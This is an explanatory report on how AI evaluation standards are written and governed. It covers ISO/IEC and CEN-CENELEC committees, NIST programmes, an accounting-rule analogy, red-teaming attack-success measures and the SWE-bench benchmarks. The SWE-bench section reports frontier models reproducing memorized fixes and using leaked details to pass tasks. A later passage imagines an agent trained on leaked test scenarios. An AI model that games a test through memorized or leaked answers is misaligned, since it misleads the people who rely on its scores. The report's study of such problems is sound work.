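Standards committees have the widest membership. SC 42 is the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its April 2026 meeting was due to bring together more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, including some from the US and China, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. SC 42's European counterpart, JTC 21, belongs to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

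European standards can also carry legal weight. Once the Commission accepts a standard under the AI Act, the law presumes that any provider following it complies with the Act, and an authority that disagrees must prove otherwise, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

In practice, taking part is expensive. European trade unions have complained that only "professional" standardisers can afford it (CEN-CENELEC seminar slides, 2026). The European Ombudsman has questioned the openness of JTC 21, whose minutes only participants can read. The committee's work was late, so in October 2025 its parent bodies let some AI standards skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well. Comments from the consultation are then held over for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm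 CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus.

Government measurement bodies employ specialists, don't depend on developers' fees and can keep test data secret. NIST has been the most active. In November 2026 it opened *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* for comment. Uplift is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, such as plan a cyberattack. The UK's AI Security Institute has influence through Inspect, its testing software, which comes with many public benchmarks installed, so assessors who use it start from the same code.

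The weakness of government bodies is that they are subject to political pressure. In August, the White House announced that it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but didn't disclose the document or its metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). NIST's uplift draft has "SI" in its title where earlier drafts had "AI", presumably to match the president's preferred term. Changing a title this way is harmless, but similar pressure on a pass threshold would be harmful.

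The accounting profession already writes criteria in public, but its SOC 2 criteria depend too much on each company's own objectives to provide a common measure of how AI systems behave. AIUC-1 is linked to insurance, which is an advantage because an insurer could eventually compare test results with claims and drop the tests that don't predict them.

Developers know their models best and can change a test within weeks, but they can also pick tests that make their models look good. Some work through consortia such as MLCommons, which writes open benchmarks and contributes to ISO drafts. Two documents in ISO/IEC's series on AI testing now cite its benchmarks as examples. MLCommons invites others to join on the grounds that "standards are made by those in the room", which also raises the concern that groups that can't afford to take part will have little say.

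### What the drafts define

As of July 2026, SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more, while JTC 21 had published 18 and was developing 35, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The main international documents on testing are an overview from ISO/IEC (2025), its draft part on red teaming, and Singapore's proposal to ISO/IEC for a part on generative AI. In Europe, CEN-CENELEC has drafts on accuracy in general (*AI trustworthiness framework*) and in computer vision systems (*Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026)). NIST is planning a general testing framework to accompany its draft on benchmarks, and NIST (2026) describes a testing programme that uses secret data.

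| Document or programme | Stage | What it settles about a measure |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42119-2, overview of testing | Published November 2025 | How to choose test practices by risk |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7, red teaming | Draft | How to plan and carry out attacks |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, generative AI | Proposal | Aims for coverage and method, without numbers such as a minimum count of prompts |
| European accuracy standard | Draft | Probably how to choose and justify metrics |
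| European vision standard | Draft of March 2026 | Formulas for about 40 metrics, from which the user chooses |
| NIST benchmark practices | Draft; comments closed in March 2026 | How to choose, run and report a benchmark |
| NIST testing framework | Outline | General concepts, with no focus on specific methods |
| NIST AI Technology Evaluation | Launched July 2026 | Common data, metrics and scoring |

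None of the documents appears to contain a full definition of a measure, though most describe how to choose one. NIST's evaluation programme comes closest because it is itself a test, but it covers only the tasks NIST has prepared.

Standards committees have a reason to specify only procedures. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 users of a skin cancer app have melanoma. An app that always answers "no melanoma" is right 99.8% of the time but finds no cancers. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that choosing a metric also means deciding which errors matter most. European standards committees usually avoid such decisions, so the paper expects the accuracy standard to leave metrics and thresholds to the provider.

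Even a measure with an exact formula can give different scores for the same system, as the vision draft shows. One of its measures, detection accuracy, divides correct detections by the sum of correct detections, missed objects and false detections. A detection is correct if the box the software draws overlaps enough with the true one. Suppose a system draws 100 boxes for 100 pedestrians. If 90 meet an overlap threshold of 0.5, the score is 90 / (90 + 10 + 10), or 82%. If only 70 meet a threshold of 0.75, it is 70 / (70 + 30 + 30), or 54%. The draft calls 0.5 typical, but an assessor could choose either threshold.

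### The model of financial reporting

In financial reporting, the bodies that write the rules do not audit companies. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the rules for company accounts in the US, and many other countries use those of the International Accounting Standards Board. An auditor who disagrees with a client about revenue can therefore point to a rule that neither of them wrote. EY had no such rule to point to when it accepted Facebook's own definition of "timely".

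Until 1973, a committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants wrote US accounting rules, and critics doubted that its part-time members could be impartial about their firms' clients. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which replaced it, has full-time members who must cut ties with their former employers. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, listed companies have had to pay a fee to fund the board, so none can stop paying because it dislikes a rule.

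SOC 2 still resembles the older arrangement, since the AICPA writes the criteria and its members audit against them. AIUC combines even more roles. AVERI is closer to FASB in one respect, because it aims to help set standards but doesn't perform audits, as *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* explains. But AVERI can't make anyone follow those standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body for accreditation and funding, which might be a suitable place for a rule-writing board.

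Companies should know the accounting rules before they prepare their accounts, but AI test questions should be kept secret from developers, who could otherwise train on them. Companies can also game precise limits in accounting. Under US rules from 1976, one test for treating a lease like a purchase was whether the payments were worth at least 90% of the asset's value, so companies arranged leases with payments worth slightly less. FASB's replacement took effect for listed companies in 2019, and an AI test that people could game for forty years would be useless for most of that time.

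FASB can also recruit from a large profession, but a board that wrote tests for dangerous capabilities might find nobody qualified if it banned all ties to developers and evaluators. It might do better to let evaluators draft the tests while the board decides the scoring rules and thresholds.

### The argument over timing

*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) calls for public, standardised testing tools now, because AI capabilities are growing faster than the ability to check them. Taylor set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company. Partnership on AI and Resaro say that tailor-made tests are expensive and hard to compare. Small companies mostly can't pay for them, though large ones can, so the organisations least able to absorb an AI failure get the weakest evaluations.

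People who would rather wait fear that a standard will lock in a poor test and that developers will train their systems to pass it. Partnership on AI and Resaro share the second worry, citing Goodhart's Law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Standards could also favour whatever is easiest to score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automated grading can push evaluators towards properties a machine can mark, at the expense of those they care about.

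SWE-bench Verified is a good test of both positions. Each task gives a model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source software projects, along with the code as it stood before the fix. Hidden tests check the model's solution. Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were faulty, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three engineers checking each one, and kept 500. AI developers then widely used those 500 tasks to show how well their models could program.

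In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In one case, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the task never mentioned.

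That makes 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every task except these would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could fairly earn.

Models could score higher by using memorized answers. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one example, the model's reasoning drew on release notes that included a detail missing from the task.

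OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, frontier models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because the sound ones make up only about 70% of the total. It could have done this without memorizing solutions, since some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient.

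The case for waiting to set a standard looks strong. SWE-bench Verified was useful for about 18 months, while an ISO standard usually takes about three years to write. If a standard had made the benchmark compulsory in 2024, assessors would still have to report scores on it, even though its creator has abandoned it.

The set of tasks and the way of grading them stopped being useful, but the share of real software faults that a model can fix is still worth measuring. A standard could have defined that measure without listing 500 public tasks. People found the test's flaws partly because everyone could inspect the same tasks. If each developer had used a private test, outsiders could not have found such flaws.

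### Secret tasks and numbered versions

One compromise is to fix the definition but keep the tasks secret and renew them. The refund agent's specification does this by drawing 500 scenarios for each test from a secret list of 4,000. If assessors returned each sample to the list, they would have used about 49% of the list after five tests (1 − 0.875^5), and almost half of the next sample would be familiar to anyone who had kept records. If they retire each sample instead, the list lasts for eight tests, or two years at one test per quarter, and then someone has to pay for new scenarios.

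Test tasks are hard to keep secret with closed models, because the developer can see every task in a test that runs on its servers. The developer can promise not to store them. NIST's programme avoids the problem by testing models in its own sealed environment, but a frontier developer may not want to hand over its model.

Secret tasks can also contain mistakes that nobody notices. Each task in SWE-bench Verified had three expert reviews, yet at least 82 of the tasks were bad. The body that holds the tasks should publish each set after retiring it, so that outsiders can find mistakes and the next set can avoid them.

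Any change that could alter a score should create a new version number. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and notes a major upgrade to the software around the model in February 2026. It runs only 484 of the 500 tasks. Scores from January and March may therefore differ because of the upgrade, although both carry the same name. Standards bodies can be careless about this too. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues refer to the European accuracy draft as prEN 18229-2, but by July that number belonged to a draft on transparency, and CEN-CENELEC now lists accuracy as part 4.

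### Linking two versions

When a new version replaces an old one, assessors can run both on the same systems for a while and work out how the scores correspond. For example, if version 2 of the refund measure adds newer attacks, an assessor could run both versions on four agents that companies have kept unchanged for this purpose.

| Frozen agent | Attack success, version 1 | Attack success, version 2 | Ratio |
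|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 1.90 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 4.4% | 2.20 |
| 3 | 4.0% | 7.4% | 1.85 |
| 4 | 8.0% | 16.8% | 2.10 |

The average ratio (geometric mean) is about 2.0, so a 1% limit under version 1 corresponds to about 2% under version 2. A new agent that scores 3.0% on version 2 would have scored about 1.5% on version 1. The 95% range is wide, at roughly 1.1% to 2.0%, because the ratio varies and there are only four agents, but this agent would almost certainly have failed the old limit. For an agent that scores 2.4% on version 2, the range is 0.9% to 1.6%, so we can't tell whether it would have passed.

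The assessor should link the two versions using only agents frozen before the old scenarios could have leaked, and should do so while the old version is still reliable. Suppose a fifth agent has trained on leaked scenarios from version 1 and scores 0.5% on the old version but 6% on the new one. Including it raises the average ratio to 2.9, and the agent with 3.0% now appears to have an old score of about 1.0%, right at the limit. Once the link is made, an unusual ratio like the fifth agent's is useful evidence that a developer has trained on the test.

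### Standardising the report first

Standardising how results are reported is less risky than standardising the test. NIST's July 2026 draft on public documentation lists fields that developers should or could fill in about their models and datasets. A similar template for test results could require the ten fields of a measure definition. Firms A and B could then keep using their own attacks, but anyone could see that one made a single attempt per scenario and the other made ten.

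A reporting template like this stays useful after particular test tasks stop being useful, and developers gain nothing by training their models towards it. But it doesn't make a weak test stronger, and two complete reports may still describe results that can't be compared. Standards committees could at least use it to see which methods assessors use before deciding which one to make standard.

### The cost to small developers

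Buying the standards is a minor expense compared with the staff time needed to follow a strict definition. The German edition of the ISO/IEC (2025) testing overview starts at €182, although a company may also have to buy another series it builds on. The refund specification requires two people to each check 600 failed attacks, which takes 60 hours at three minutes per check. Each change to the agent voids the result, and the company changed its agent 14 times in six months. At that rate, a year of full retests would need about 1,680 hours of checking, close to a full-time job.

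A less demanding rule could require a short screening test after each change. The company might run 100 scenarios once each and order a full test if four or more attacks succeed. This would detect a rise in the attack success rate from 1% to 5% about 74% of the time, and would lead to an unnecessary full test after about 2% of changes that leave the rate at 1%. The International Network considers it an open question whether evaluations that use less computing power count as good practice.

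MLCommons argues that open benchmarks help start-ups by letting them use the same tests as large companies without licence fees. But openness also helped to ruin SWE-bench Verified. A small developer could practise on public scenarios and take the official test on secret ones, preferably with a public body paying part of the cost.

### Recognition across borders

A company that sells in several countries would rather not take a different test in each. European committees can adopt international standards in full, but they don't always do so. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't fit the AI Act's quality management requirements, so one of these committees, JTC 21, wrote its own standard. Under the AI Act, an assessor from outside the EU can act as a notified body only if its country has an agreement with the EU.

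Recognition has had some success in financial reporting. Since 2007, the SEC has accepted foreign companies' accounts prepared under international rules without requiring them to convert the figures to US rules. Accreditation bodies have also agreed to treat laboratories accredited by one another as equally reliable.

For AI, countries could share a measurement without sharing a threshold. If a laboratory in Singapore finds that 1.3% of attacks on the refund agent succeed, a country with a 2% limit can accept the agent and one with a 1% limit can reject it, and neither has to repeat the test. The laboratory would need to report each language separately, since a good average over six languages could hide a bad result in the language a country's customers speak. Governments would also want evidence that foreign laboratories get similar results, which they can't assume given the 23-point gap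 between Singapore and Korea on one agent.

Recognition will be hardest for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a government may have to accept a result without seeing the tasks. The ten members of the International Network, including the US, the UK and the EU, have at least practised testing together. China takes part in ISO/IEC's SC 42 but doesn't belong to the Network. A shared measure for Chinese and American models would therefore probably have to come through ISO/IEC, whose current proposal for generative AI avoids numbers.
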